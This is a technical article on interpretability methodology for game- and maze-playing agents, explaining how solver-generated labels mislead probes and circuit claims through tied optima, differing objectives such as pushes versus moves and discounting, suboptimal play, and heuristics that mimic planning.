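# Non-unique optima and suboptimal agents: when a solver's answer is the wrong label for what an agent computes

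## What a solver's answer can and cannot show about an agent

Interpretability is the study of which facts about its input a neural network stores and which steps turn that input into an output. Some of this research is on agents, which are networks that choose actions, such as moves in a board game or steps through a maze. Researchers use games and mazes because their rules are exact, so a program called a solver can compute the best move or plan without any reference to the network. Examples of solvers include A* search, which finds a shortest path through a maze, and exhaustive search through a game's possible continuations.

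Researchers train a network to play and run a solver on the same positions. They then test whether they can read the solver's move from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes a position), or whether some component of the network computes that move. The solver's move, used as the correct answer in these tests, is a solver label. An agent label comes instead from what the agent itself goes on to do. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses agent labels for networks that build a tour through a set of cities. The probe's target is the city that the same network picks some steps later, whether or not that city comes next on the shortest tour.

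A solver's answer describes the game, but it also describes the agent only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, researchers make one of two errors. They conclude either that the agent lacks a representation or computation it has (a false negative) or that it has one it lacks (a false positive).

### The basic terms

An agent is in an open room, with the goal two cells to the right and one cell up. It can step LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN, and it loses one point for each step.

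The agent's policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. In this state, the policy might give RIGHT a probability of 70% and UP 30%. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. An agent that walks straight to the goal needs three steps, so under its policy this state has a value of −3. The value is lower under a policy that wanders. In chess, value is usually a forecast of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

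Single actions have values too. Stepping RIGHT and then playing perfectly costs three points in all. So does stepping UP, while stepping LEFT costs five. The optimal action set contains every action that achieves the best possible value in a state. If Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards, the set is

O(s) = { a : Q*(s, a) = max over a′ of Q*(s, a′) }.

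The definition is simpler for shortest-path problems. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimal actions as those that lead to a cell with the smallest remaining distance to the goal. In the open room, this set is {RIGHT, UP}. When the set has more than one member, the actions are tied, and a solver that must return a single move needs a tie-breaking rule. That rule may be arbitrary, such as the order in which a programmer typed the four directions. An agent is suboptimal if its behaviour falls short of the best achievable value.

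A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a label from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. For the agent in the room, h might be 32 activations, and the probe would return four scores, one per direction.

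A probe's score means little without a comparison, because the classifier may have learned the task by itself. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers* with the example of a probe that scores 87.8. One useful comparison is a baseline probe, which is the same classifier trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. For example, suppose the label is whether the agent will ever step on a given cell. No agent steps on a wall, so a probe trained only on the map gets every wall right, and those successes are no evidence about the agent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different check, in which they assigned outputs at random so that a probe could score well only by memorising them.

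Plain accuracy is also misleading when one label dominates. The F1 score addresses this by combining precision, the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of that label's true occurrences that the probe identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 100 cells each have one of five labels (NEVER or one of the four directions in which the agent will push a box) and 90 are labelled NEVER, a probe that always predicts NEVER is 90% accurate. Its F1 is about 0.95 for NEVER and 0 for each direction, so the average over the five labels, the macro F1, is only 0.19. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), whose data had this kind of imbalance, reports macro F1 instead of accuracy.

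Probes find what is present in a network's activations, while activation patching tests what the output depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input that differs in one respect, overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and sees how the output changes. For example, two mazes might differ only in whether a door is open, and the agent heads for the door when it is open. Pasting activations from the closed-door maze into the open-door run at the door's cell tests whether the overwritten activations are necessary for that behaviour. If the agent turns away, they carried information that the move needed. Pasting open-door activations into the closed-door run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore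 the behaviour. Neither result implies the other, and both concern only what differs between the two inputs.

Researchers often measure the size of such an effect in log odds, log(p/(1−p)) for a move with probability p. A patch that cuts a move's probability from 50% to 12% lowers its log odds by about 2. The measure is most useful near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which is less than one percentage point but requires a 9.22 increase in the network's raw score for that option.

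A circuit claim is a claim that particular network components carry out a stated computation, for instance that two components of a maze agent compare the lengths of two corridors and pass on the shorter. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Researchers often bring the solver into a circuit claim through what they measure. They track the log odds of the solver's move, find components whose patching lowers them, and describe those components as computing the optimal move. Patching supports the choice of components, but the description of what they compute needs separate evidence.

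### Three settings

Grid navigation is the simplest setting. An agent moves one cell at a time around walls towards a goal, and sometimes must complete another task on the way. In the version Okcu and colleagues use, a language model receives a 9×9 map as text and must collect a key before it can pass a locked door. That layout has only 142 valid states, so a solver can find the shortest remaining route from each one.

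Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle. In Bush and colleagues' version, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner without a target makes the level unsolvable. An early mistake can therefore cause a failure many moves later, which is why Sokoban is a common test of planning, including for recurrent networks that run several rounds of internal computation before each move.

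Interpretability researchers use "chess puzzle" to mean a position with a single winning move. Each puzzle comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from that position. For example, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and a rook delivers mate. No program can search the whole of chess, but the win in a puzzle is usually short and forced, so an engine's answer is dependable. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used such puzzles to study the chess network Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

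### Five premises

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims in interpretability must list the assumptions behind those claims, test at least one, and state how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Inferring what an agent computes from a solver's label requires five assumptions.

Scoring a probe against a solver's answer assumes that the optimum is unique. The solver's label names one move, so the test counts every other move as an error. In the open room, a probe that reads UP from the activations is marked wrong if the solver happened to return RIGHT, even if both moves are optimal.

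Using a solver's answer to judge an agent's plan assumes that the two share an objective. Suppose the solver minimises steps, but training rewarded the agent for reaching the goal at any time before a cut-off. The agent can then take a detour and still earn full reward, even though its plan has more steps than the solver's.

A solver's answer is a suitable label only if the agent finds the optimum. Jenner and colleagues explain that if the network fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to represent the optimal line. The network might be looking ahead along some other line, but a researcher would struggle to show this without knowing which line.

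Okcu and colleagues list three sources of an agent's bad move: the agent represents the state wrongly, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it has the right information but that information doesn't determine its action. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) points out, for a similar set of causes, that inconsistent behaviour alone does not show which one is responsible. Good moves are also ambiguous, because a network can contain the solver's answer as a by-product without using it to choose its move.

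Matching a solver's answers is evidence that an agent plans only if nothing simpler than planning predicts the same answers. A heuristic is a rule that picks actions from features of the current state without working out future consequences. "Step towards the goal" is a heuristic, and in an open room it agrees with a shortest-path solver at every step. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a disagreement state, one in which the candidate explanations predict different actions. For example, when the goal is on the far side of a long wall, the heuristic moves the agent into the wall, while the solver's path goes around it.

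| Premise | What happens when it fails | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum is unique | The agent represents an equally good move that the solver did not return | False negative |
| Solver and agent share an objective | The agent plans towards something else | False negative |
| The agent finds the optimum | The agent plans, but badly or only in part | False negative |
| The output reflects what the agent computed | The agent computes the best move and plays another | False negative, if the researcher judges by the move |
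| | The activations contain the label, but the agent does not use it | False positive, if the researcher takes presence for use |
| Nothing simpler than planning predicts the label | A heuristic produces the same moves | False positive |

The last column gives the usual error, but exceptions are easy to construct. If a solver breaks every tie in favour of UP, a probe can learn to reproduce that rule from the map coordinates stored in the activations. It then matches labels that the agent never computed, which is a false positive. Similarly, if two objectives coincide on all the test positions, a researcher may credit the agent with the wrong one.

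The table can still help researchers interpret a probe's result. If the probe fails to match the solver, they should suspect ties, a different objective or weak play before concluding that the agent has no plan. They should also be wary of a successful probe, which may be detecting heuristics or information the agent does not use. Failure is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising the literature on probes, calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at one place in the network. The evidence is weaker still with a solver label, because the agent may have had no reason to form the plan the researcher was looking for.

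### Action, plan and algorithm

Part of the trouble comes from the word "optimal", which researchers apply to three different things.

An action is optimal if it belongs to the optimal action set. Checking this requires only the solver and the agent's output. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and it is optimal if carrying it out would achieve the best possible value. To show that a network represents such a plan, a researcher has to find the later steps in the activations and, if the claim is that the agent acts on them, show that changing them changes what the agent does. An algorithm, the procedure that produced the plan or action, is optimal if it returns a best answer for every position it might face. A* search is optimal in this sense as long as its estimate of the remaining distance never exceeds the true distance.

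None of the three determines the others. The agent that steps towards the goal in an open room takes optimal actions without a plan. An agent can also have an optimal plan and still take a suboptimal action, if it represents the best route but then turns the wrong way. An agent with a flawless search procedure and an unusual objective will look incompetent when judged against a solver that counts steps. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) states that "Behavior does not fix the circuit": even two agents that make identical moves everywhere may work differently inside.

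Planning does not require optimality. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, and a poor planner can do all of this. An optimal plan in the activations also does not reveal how the agent arrived at it. Jenner and colleagues separate look-ahead, which follows one line of play into the future, from search, which compares several. A chess network could represent every move of the solver's principal variation, and rely on it, without having considered an alternative. Evidence of search would have to include the lines that the network considered and rejected, but a solver label contains only the line the solver chose.

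## Several equally good actions

The optimal action set O(s) often has more than one member. Let k(s) be the number of actions in it. On a grid where every step subtracts one point, finding the whole set takes little more work than finding one path, because a single search outward from the goal gives every cell's distance.

Whole plans can tie as well. The number of shortest paths from a cell is the sum of the numbers for the cells its optimal actions lead to, where the goal's number is 1. A cell at the start of a corridor that opens into a wide room, for example, can have a single optimal action but many optimal plans.

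Some ties come from symmetry. In noughts and crosses, the four corner openings are rotations of one another, so they have the same value. Other ties arise because the order of two steps makes no difference. RIGHT then DOWN leads to the same cell as DOWN then RIGHT, and in Sokoban two boxes that don't obstruct each other can go to their targets in either order, at least if the solver counts pushes and not steps. Ties also occur when the routes around either side of an obstacle are equally long, or when a chess position has two equally good lines.

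Whether two routes tie can depend on how finely the task measures length. If each road in a network has a random real-valued length, two routes almost never have the same total, but they often do if every length is 1, 2 or 3. *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (2026) points out that when lengths are estimated, no finite sample can certify that one of two paths with the same true length is better. The usual remedy is to accept any path whose length is within some tolerance ε of the best. The same rule for actions gives a looser set, { a : Q*(s, a) ≥ max over a′ of Q*(s, a′) − ε }. Increasing ε admits more near-ties and eventually admits real mistakes.

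### An optimal agent that scores 68.75%

Suppose the goal is two cells to the right and two cells down, with no walls in between. A shortest path has two RIGHT steps and two DOWN steps in any order, so there are six shortest paths. The agent always moves optimally and, when RIGHT and DOWN are tied, in effect picks one at random with equal probability. The solver returns RIGHT whenever RIGHT is optimal. A researcher runs the solver in every cell the agent visits and counts how often the solver's move matches the agent's.

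The first two steps are always tied, because the agent still has to travel in both directions. The third step is tied only if the first two went in different directions, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the agent has only one direction left. The fourth step is never tied. On average, 2.5 of the 4 steps are tied. The agent matches the solver on half of those and on all of the other 1.5, so the agreement is (2.5 × ½ + 1.5) / 4 = 68.75%. Every move was optimal, so a score that accepts any member of O(s) would be 100%.

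The figure depends on how the agent breaks ties, which has nothing to do with how well it plays. It also depends on whether the researcher compares single steps or whole paths from the start:

| Optimal agent | Steps matching the solver | Whole paths matching the solver | Steps in the optimal action set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes RIGHT in every tie | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breaks ties at random | 68.75% | 25% | 100% |
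| Takes DOWN in every tie | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The gap is wider in larger rooms. When the goal is ten cells right and ten down, there are 184,756 shortest paths. The coin-tossing agent matches the solver on 58.8% of steps and reproduces the solver's whole path about once in a thousand attempts.

The same calculation works for any set of states. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and σ(a|s) the probability that the solver does, where both pick only from O(s). If the two choices are independent, they match with probability Σ π(a|s) σ(a|s), summed over the optimal actions. If either of them picks evenly, it gives each optimal action a probability of 1/k(s), and the sum comes to 1/k(s) whatever the other does. The expected agreement over n states is therefore the mean of 1/k:

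A = (1/n) × Σ 1/k(sᵢ).

In the small grid, k is 2 on 2.5 steps and 1 on the other 1.5, which gives 0.6875 again.

The formula assumes that the agent and solver break ties independently and that at least one of them does so evenly. But trained agents often prefer one of the tied actions. An agent that takes RIGHT in 70% of ties between RIGHT and DOWN will match a solver that always takes RIGHT in 70% of those ties, and a solver that always takes DOWN in 30%.

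Independence fails completely when the agent learned from the solver. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes that A* had solved with a fixed tie-breaking rule. Some of the models had to output both A*'s path and the record of its search, which runs to thousands of symbols. Given enough training data, these models reproduced the whole sequence without an error on more than 90% of the test mazes, which required learning the tie-breaking rule. For such a model, agreement far above the mean of 1/k is genuine, because the model breaks ties as the solver does.

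### Probes that learn the solver's rule

Ties can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe that read the coin-tossing agent's next move perfectly would score 68.75% against the solver's labels. A probe that always output RIGHT, whatever the activations, would score 81.25%, because RIGHT is the solver's move on every tied step and on half of the others. A probe that detected whether the goal was still somewhere to the right could output RIGHT when it was and DOWN when it wasn't, and score 100%.

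The agent's activations very likely contain the goal's location, since the agent needs it to reach the goal. The probe's perfect score therefore shows that the agent has located the goal, but not which of the six paths it will take or whether it has chosen one.

Macro F1 would detect the probe that always answers RIGHT, but not the one that has learned the rule. A baseline probe trained on the coordinates of the agent and the goal would help detect the second, because it would also score 100%. The comparison is less reliable when the raw input is an image or a text description of the map, because a linear probe can't easily work out relative position from either. The probe on the activations may then beat the baseline only because the network has computed where the goal is, and a researcher could mistake that advantage for evidence of a plan.

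Some datasets put the tie-breaking rule directly in the input. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides data for training networks to imitate 30 textbook algorithms, including several for shortest paths. Every node in a graph has a number between 0 and 1 that gives its place in an ordering. When an algorithm could explore either of two nodes next, it must choose the one with the smaller number. A probe trained on the resulting labels could settle many ties by comparing two numbers from the input.

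Other rules are much harder to learn. Jore and Liu (2026), in *Bifurcation Models*, call the choice of one label among several correct ones a "hidden selector", and prove that it can be highly irregular even when each family of correct answers varies smoothly with the input. They tested this on two toy problems by making the label alternate between two valid answers as the input increased. On the first problem, with the input range cut into 64 intervals, a model trained on these labels had a test error of about 10.6. A model trained towards whichever valid answer was nearest to its starting point had an error of 0.0028.

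These networks were learning a numerical function, but the same difficulty can affect a probe. A search program may choose between two equally good routes according to the order in which it examined the cells, and a wall far from both routes can change that order. The probe would then do badly on tied states even if the agent had a clear plan. Erratic tie-breaking therefore tends to produce false negatives, while a simple tie-breaking rule tends to produce false positives.

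Researchers can check whether a probe has learned the solver's tie-breaking rule by training it separately on two sets of labels, one from a solver that takes RIGHT in every tie and one from a solver that takes DOWN. Both sets are optimal, and the agent is the same for both. The agent takes only one of the two moves in any tied state, so a probe that scores close to 100% on both sets must be getting the solver's choice from something other than the agent's own choice.

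### Labels from many runs

A researcher can run the solver many times with random tie-breaking, rather than choosing one tie-breaking rule, and use the frequency of each choice as the label. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, did this for two algorithms from the CLRS benchmark. One was Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest path from a source node to every other node in a weighted graph. Its output lists each node's parent, the node just before it on the path. They ran the algorithm 20 times on each graph, shuffling the order in which it considered the nodes, and recorded how often each node was the parent of each other node. They then trained a network to predict these frequencies. Using 50 or 100 runs changed the frequencies too little to justify the extra computation. To get ties, they had to replace the benchmark's real-valued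 edge weights with the whole numbers 1, 2 and 3.

After training on graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, they drew five solutions per graph from the network's predictions, using two sampling methods. With 5 nodes, all five draws gave the same correct solution, probably because only one existed. With 16 nodes, 90% to 92% of the draws were correct and a typical graph yielded two different solutions. With 64 nodes, four times the largest training size, all five draws differed but only 40% to 54% were correct. Draws taken directly from the labels, the 20-run frequencies, were correct at every size, so the errors came from the network's predictions.

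Results were much worse for the second algorithm, depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph as far as possible before backing up. On graphs of 64 nodes, no sampling method produced a correct result more than 5% of the time, even when sampling from the frequencies themselves. Kujawa and colleagues suspect that averaging many solutions into one table of probabilities blurs the differences between them.

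In a triangle, for example, depth-first search from node 0 is equally likely to visit node 1 and then node 2, or node 2 and then node 1. Node 1's parent is therefore 0 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, and node 2's parent is 0 or 1 equally often. If a program draws the two parents independently, a quarter of its draws make 0 the parent of both nodes, and another quarter make nodes 1 and 2 each other's parent. Depth-first search never produces either result.

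Bellman-Ford avoids this problem because, when every edge has a positive weight, any optimal parent for one node is compatible with any optimal parent for another. Labels for an agent's next action have the same property, since any sequence of optimal actions is an optimal path. Labels for the cells an agent will visit lack this property. In the grid, the coin-tossing agent visits the cell to the right of the start half the time and the cell below the start half the time, but no shortest path visits both.

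Kujawa and colleagues changed the scoring for a related reason. The benchmark normally reports the share of nodes whose parent matches the label. When a problem has several correct solutions, accepting any parent that occurs in at least one of them would let an incorrect mixture of two solutions score 100%. They therefore count a solution as correct only if some run of the algorithm could produce it. On 64-node graphs, a network trained in the benchmark's ordinary way got 98% of nodes right, but only 21% of whole solutions.

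They also tried a simpler way to get several solutions by renumbering the nodes of one graph and running an ordinary network on each version. Once they translated the node numbers back, the solution was the same for all five renumberings. Changing only the position numbers that the benchmark uses to break ties did not produce a second correct solution either. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few ties for the networks to learn what the position numbers were for. With real-valued edge weights, the shortest path is usually unique anyway. The result therefore does not show that networks lack a tie-breaking rule, but a researcher who renumbers the input and gets the same answer cannot conclude that it is the only one.

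### Mazes with one path and mazes with several

Many maze studies avoid ties by using mazes with only one path. The mazes in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) are spanning trees, which connect every cell without loops, so exactly one path joins the start to the end. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, present software that can generate mazes with or without loops. In a setting called percolation, it builds a spanning tree and then opens each remaining wall with probability p. Each opened wall creates a loop. The software labels mazes with A*, which does not distinguish between paths of equal length, so they warn that the solution to a looped maze may not be unique.

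The type of maze affects how researchers should read a score. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) used both spanning-tree mazes and mazes with loops, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the entire stored path. This is a fair test on spanning trees. On the looped mazes, taken from Lehnert and colleagues' fixed-rule dataset, a model also has to learn which of several shortest paths A* would return.

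Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, report figures that suggest the size of the effect. Their better model reproduced the labelled path exactly in 82.4% of single-path mazes and 70.7% of mazes with some loops, while the share of its paths that went through no walls rose from 84.0% to 87.1%. So about 16% of its answers in the looped mazes were possible routes that differed from the label, compared with under 2% in the single-path mazes. Some of these routes were as short as the labelled path and others were detours, but the figures do not separate the two. For this reason, the researchers call the exact-match score on looped mazes a lower bound.

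Single-path mazes remove this uncertainty. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) uses only such mazes to study how a transformer stores a maze's layout. The restriction does little harm to that work, because the main finding concerns which cells connect to which. It would matter much more for a claim that a network computes shortest paths, because the only path through a maze is also the shortest, and a network that finds any route gets a perfect score.

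Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) show what such a test can miss in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They studied DT-Net, a recurrent network that other researchers had trained on single-path mazes 9 pixels on a side, all of which started at a dead end. Given enough rounds of computation, it solved all the single-path test mazes that also started at a dead end, even those 99 pixels on a side. From these results alone, it seemed to have learned a general method for finding paths.

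When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell sharply, and more computation did not help. Its wrong answers still contained the loops. Dead-end filling, a simple procedure, fails the same way. It repeatedly blocks off any cell with only one open neighbour, other than the start and the goal, until none is left. In a maze without loops, only the solution path remains. A cell on a loop always has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure never removes it. The researchers ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and DT-Net's output matched the result on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong.

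Even the match between DT-Net and dead-end filling was incomplete. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on the smallest mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves such mazes. They also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Training with a percolation of just 0.01 sharply raised accuracy across the test mazes, but the new networks performed less well on larger mazes, and no known algorithm clearly described what they did.

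### Reducing the error

The most direct way to remove the false negatives that ties cause is set-valued scoring, which accepts a predicted action if it belongs to O(s). For whole plans, Knutson and colleagues accept any valid path of minimal length. One of their networks got full credit for a nine-step path that differed from the solver's nine-step path. In another maze, it returned an eleven-step path where eight steps were enough, and got no credit.

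Counting any optimal action as correct does not remove the false positives. A probe that has learned to answer RIGHT whenever RIGHT is optimal still scores 100%. Guessing also becomes easier. In the small grid, a random choice among the four directions matches the solver's label 25% of the time but falls in the optimal action set 40.6% of the time, so any baseline must be scored the same way as the probe. The problem is worse if a model gets several attempts. On data with random tie-breaking, Lehnert and colleagues counted a maze as solved if any of 64 sampled answers contained an optimal path. This shows that the model can produce an optimal path, but not that it usually does.

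Listing every correct plan may also be impossible. *Proximal Targets* (2026) trains networks on Sudoku puzzles with 2 to 64 answers, using the answer nearest to the network's current draft as the target. For sparser puzzles with more than 10,000 answers, listing them all is impractical, so it uses a solver's answers as targets again. Where a full list exists, a researcher could likewise score a probe for plans against the nearest correct plan, but the longer the list, the closer that plan will tend to be by chance.

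Label distributions keep more information than a set because they also record how often each action occurs. But those frequencies depend on how the solver randomises. Suppose the agent in the grid has one step RIGHT and two steps DOWN left. A solver that breaks each tie evenly goes RIGHT next half the time, while one that picks evenly among the three remaining paths does so a third of the time. Neither figure describes an agent that always goes DOWN. A probe that correctly predicts a 50–50 split has detected that the two actions are tied, which is a fact about the maze. Sampling can also miss rare solutions. An option that comes up 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

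A researcher can also keep only the states with a unique optimum. For a probe that predicts the next action, these are the states with k(s) = 1. For a probe that predicts a whole plan, they are the states with only one optimal plan, since ties can still occur after a unique optimal first action. The solver's tie-breaking rule then has no effect on the labels, so a probe cannot gain accuracy by learning it.

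Keeping only the states with a single optimal action makes the test narrower and possibly easier. In the small grid, this filter keeps an average of 1.5 steps out of 4, all near the end, when the goal is straight ahead. The heuristic "step towards the goal" gets all of these right, so they don't test planning. Walls can create forced moves that take more foresight, but single-path mazes are full of forced moves, and DT-Net solved many such mazes without learning to find shortest paths. The researcher therefore has to check what else would produce the same answers in the remaining states.

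## When solver and agent optimise different things

An action is optimal only relative to an objective. Q* adds up rewards, so a different reward gives a different Q* and possibly a different set of optimal actions. An agent can play optimally for the reward it trained on and still choose a different action from the solver. Set-valued scoring handles exact ties, but it doesn't help if none of the solver's optimal actions is optimal under the agent's reward.

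### Pushes and moves in Sokoban

Sokoban players measure a solution by its moves, which include every step the player takes, or by its pushes. *Improved Heuristic and Tie-Breaking for Optimally Solving Sokoban* (Pereira, Holte and colleagues, 2016) defines an optimal solution as one with the fewest pushes. Counting pushes makes the search smaller. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) branches only on pushes, and treats two boards as the same state if the boxes are in the same places and the player could walk from one position to the other. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses a breadth-first search over single steps, so the first solution it finds has the fewest moves. The *soukoban* solver (Docs.rs) has a setting for each objective, but by default it looks for any solution as quickly as possible.

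The two objectives disagree on this small level, where # is a wall, @ the player, $ the box and the dot its target:

```
#######
###.  #
# @$  #
# #  ##
# # ###
#   ###
#######
```

The box has to go up one cell, so the player must get below it. In the push-optimal plan, the player walks left and around the bottom of the level in eight steps, then pushes the box up, for a total of nine moves and one push. The move-optimal plan is RIGHT, DOWN, RIGHT, UP, RIGHT, UP, LEFT, which pushes the box right, then up, then left onto the target in seven moves and three pushes.

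For the first action, a solver that counts moves has the optimal action set {RIGHT}. A solver that counts pushes has the optimal action set {LEFT, UP, DOWN}, which shares no action with the first. RIGHT is not optimal for this solver because it commits the player to three pushes. The other three actions leave the box where it is, and even stepping into a wall adds no pushes.

Labels for whole plans can also be wrong. One of Bush and colleagues' labels gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each cell. In the push-optimal plan, the box's starting cell is labelled UP and every other cell is labelled NEVER. In the move-optimal plan, the starting cell is labelled RIGHT, one other cell UP and another LEFT. A probe that decoded a move-optimal agent's plan perfectly would not match the push-optimal labels on any of these three cells.

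Sokoban agents usually train on a reward described in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off and gains 10 for finishing the level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trains its agent on this reward, and *VAGEN* (2025) uses the same step penalty, placement reward and finishing bonus for agents built on vision-language models. If four boxes start off their targets, the box rewards and penalties sum to 4 in any solution. A solution with T moves therefore earns 14 − 0.1T, regardless of the number of pushes. Without discounting, the agent maximises its reward by minimising moves, so a push-optimal solver gives the wrong labels for it.

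A solver's description may not reveal which objective it uses. Taufeeque and colleagues published A* solutions for their levels, using the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target as the heuristic. That sum never exceeds the number of pushes still needed, and every push is also a move, so the heuristic is valid whether the search minimises pushes or moves. Anyone who uses such solutions as labels should check how the search counted steps that don't push a box.

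### Distance metrics in chess endgames

Chess programmers have solved all endgames with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tablebases, which give the result of each position under perfect play and usually a distance for ranking moves that lead to the same result. Distance to mate is the number of plies (single moves by one side) until checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser resists as long as possible. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses tables with this metric.

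Distance to zeroing is the number of plies until a capture or pawn move that preserves the result. It matters because a capture or pawn move resets the count for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without either. The free Syzygy tables use this metric. Suppose White can force mate in three moves by ignoring a black pawn, or can capture the pawn and mate in ten. Ranking by distance to mate favours the faster mate, while ranking by distance to zeroing favours the capture.

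For an agent rewarded only for the result, with no discounting, every winning move has the same value. If a position has twelve winning moves and two of them lead to the fastest mate, an agent that picks among the twelve with equal probability will match the table's fastest moves one time in six, without making a mistake.

Leela's evaluation is of this kind. According to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), it is a number from −1 to 1 that predicts the expected result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Haque and colleagues mention that Leela has a separate output that predicts how many plies remain. A probe might therefore find information about speed in the network even if the main evaluation does not reflect it.

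Haque and colleagues compared Leela with the tables in endgames of three and four pieces, using positions where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. Without any search, their stronger network made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with king and queen against king. It made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions with queen against rook (0.25%), and 20,884 in 4.73 million with a pawn on each side (0.44%). A search of 400 simulations per move reduced these last two counts to 46 and 423.

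*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used the same definition of a mistake and added five-piece endgames. The researchers weakened Leela to match the rival engine Stockfish. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones.

Neither study measured how often Leela's winning move was also the fastest, and Haque and colleagues leave to future work the cases where Leela preserves a win but prolongs it. The low error rates therefore justify using the tables' results, but not their fastest moves, as labels for Leela.

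### How discounting changes the preference for speed

Many training algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the only reward is 1 for winning. Without discounting, a win after 5 steps and a win after 50 are both worth 1. With γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.951 and 0.605, so the agent has a reason to win quickly, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed. If losing gives a reward of −1, discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay a loss.

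When the reward already includes a step cost, discounting can strengthen or weaken the preference for speed. Let c be the cost per step and R the total reward on the last step, which is 11 in the one-box level. Taking T + 1 steps when T would do lowers the value by

(γc + (1 − γ)R) × γᵀ⁻¹.

Without discounting, an extra step lowers the return by c, or 0.1. With γ = 0.97, the discount in Taufeeque and colleagues' training, it lowers the return by 0.36 when the solution takes 7 moves. The loss is below 0.1 for solutions of 49 moves or more, and only 0.02 at 100 moves. Discounting therefore makes the agent more careful about wasted steps near the end of a level, but almost removes its preference for speed when the end is far away.

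Discounting can change which plan is best. Suppose one plan solves a four-box level in 30 moves and places the boxes on moves 24, 26, 28 and 30. Another takes 32 moves but places them on moves 5, 10, 15 and 32. Undiscounted, the first plan earns 11.0 and the second 10.8. With γ = 0.97, the first earns 3.95 and the second 4.50, because three of the placement rewards arrive much earlier. The move-optimal solver would return the first plan, while an agent that maximised discounted reward would choose the second.

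### Near-ties and the ε-optimal action set

The gap of an action is the value lost by taking it instead of the best one:

Δ(s, a) = max over a′ of Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a).

The ε-optimal action set, O_ε(s), contains the actions for which this gap is within the tolerance ε from the previous section.

Two actions are in a near-tie if their values differ by less than the agent's typical estimation error. The agent may then choose the worse action even if its method of choosing is sound. If each estimate is within δ of the true value and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, that action's gap is at most 2δ, so 2δ is a natural choice for ε.

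The table applies this to the first move in the small Sokoban level. It includes 0.01 as a second value for the step penalty because *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the type of network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, gives that value. UP and DOWN each waste one step against a wall, and LEFT wastes two steps in total.

| Step cost | Discount γ | Gap of UP and DOWN | Gap of LEFT | ε-optimal set for ε = 0.15 |
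|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | RIGHT, UP, DOWN |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | all four |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.70 | RIGHT |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.56 | RIGHT |

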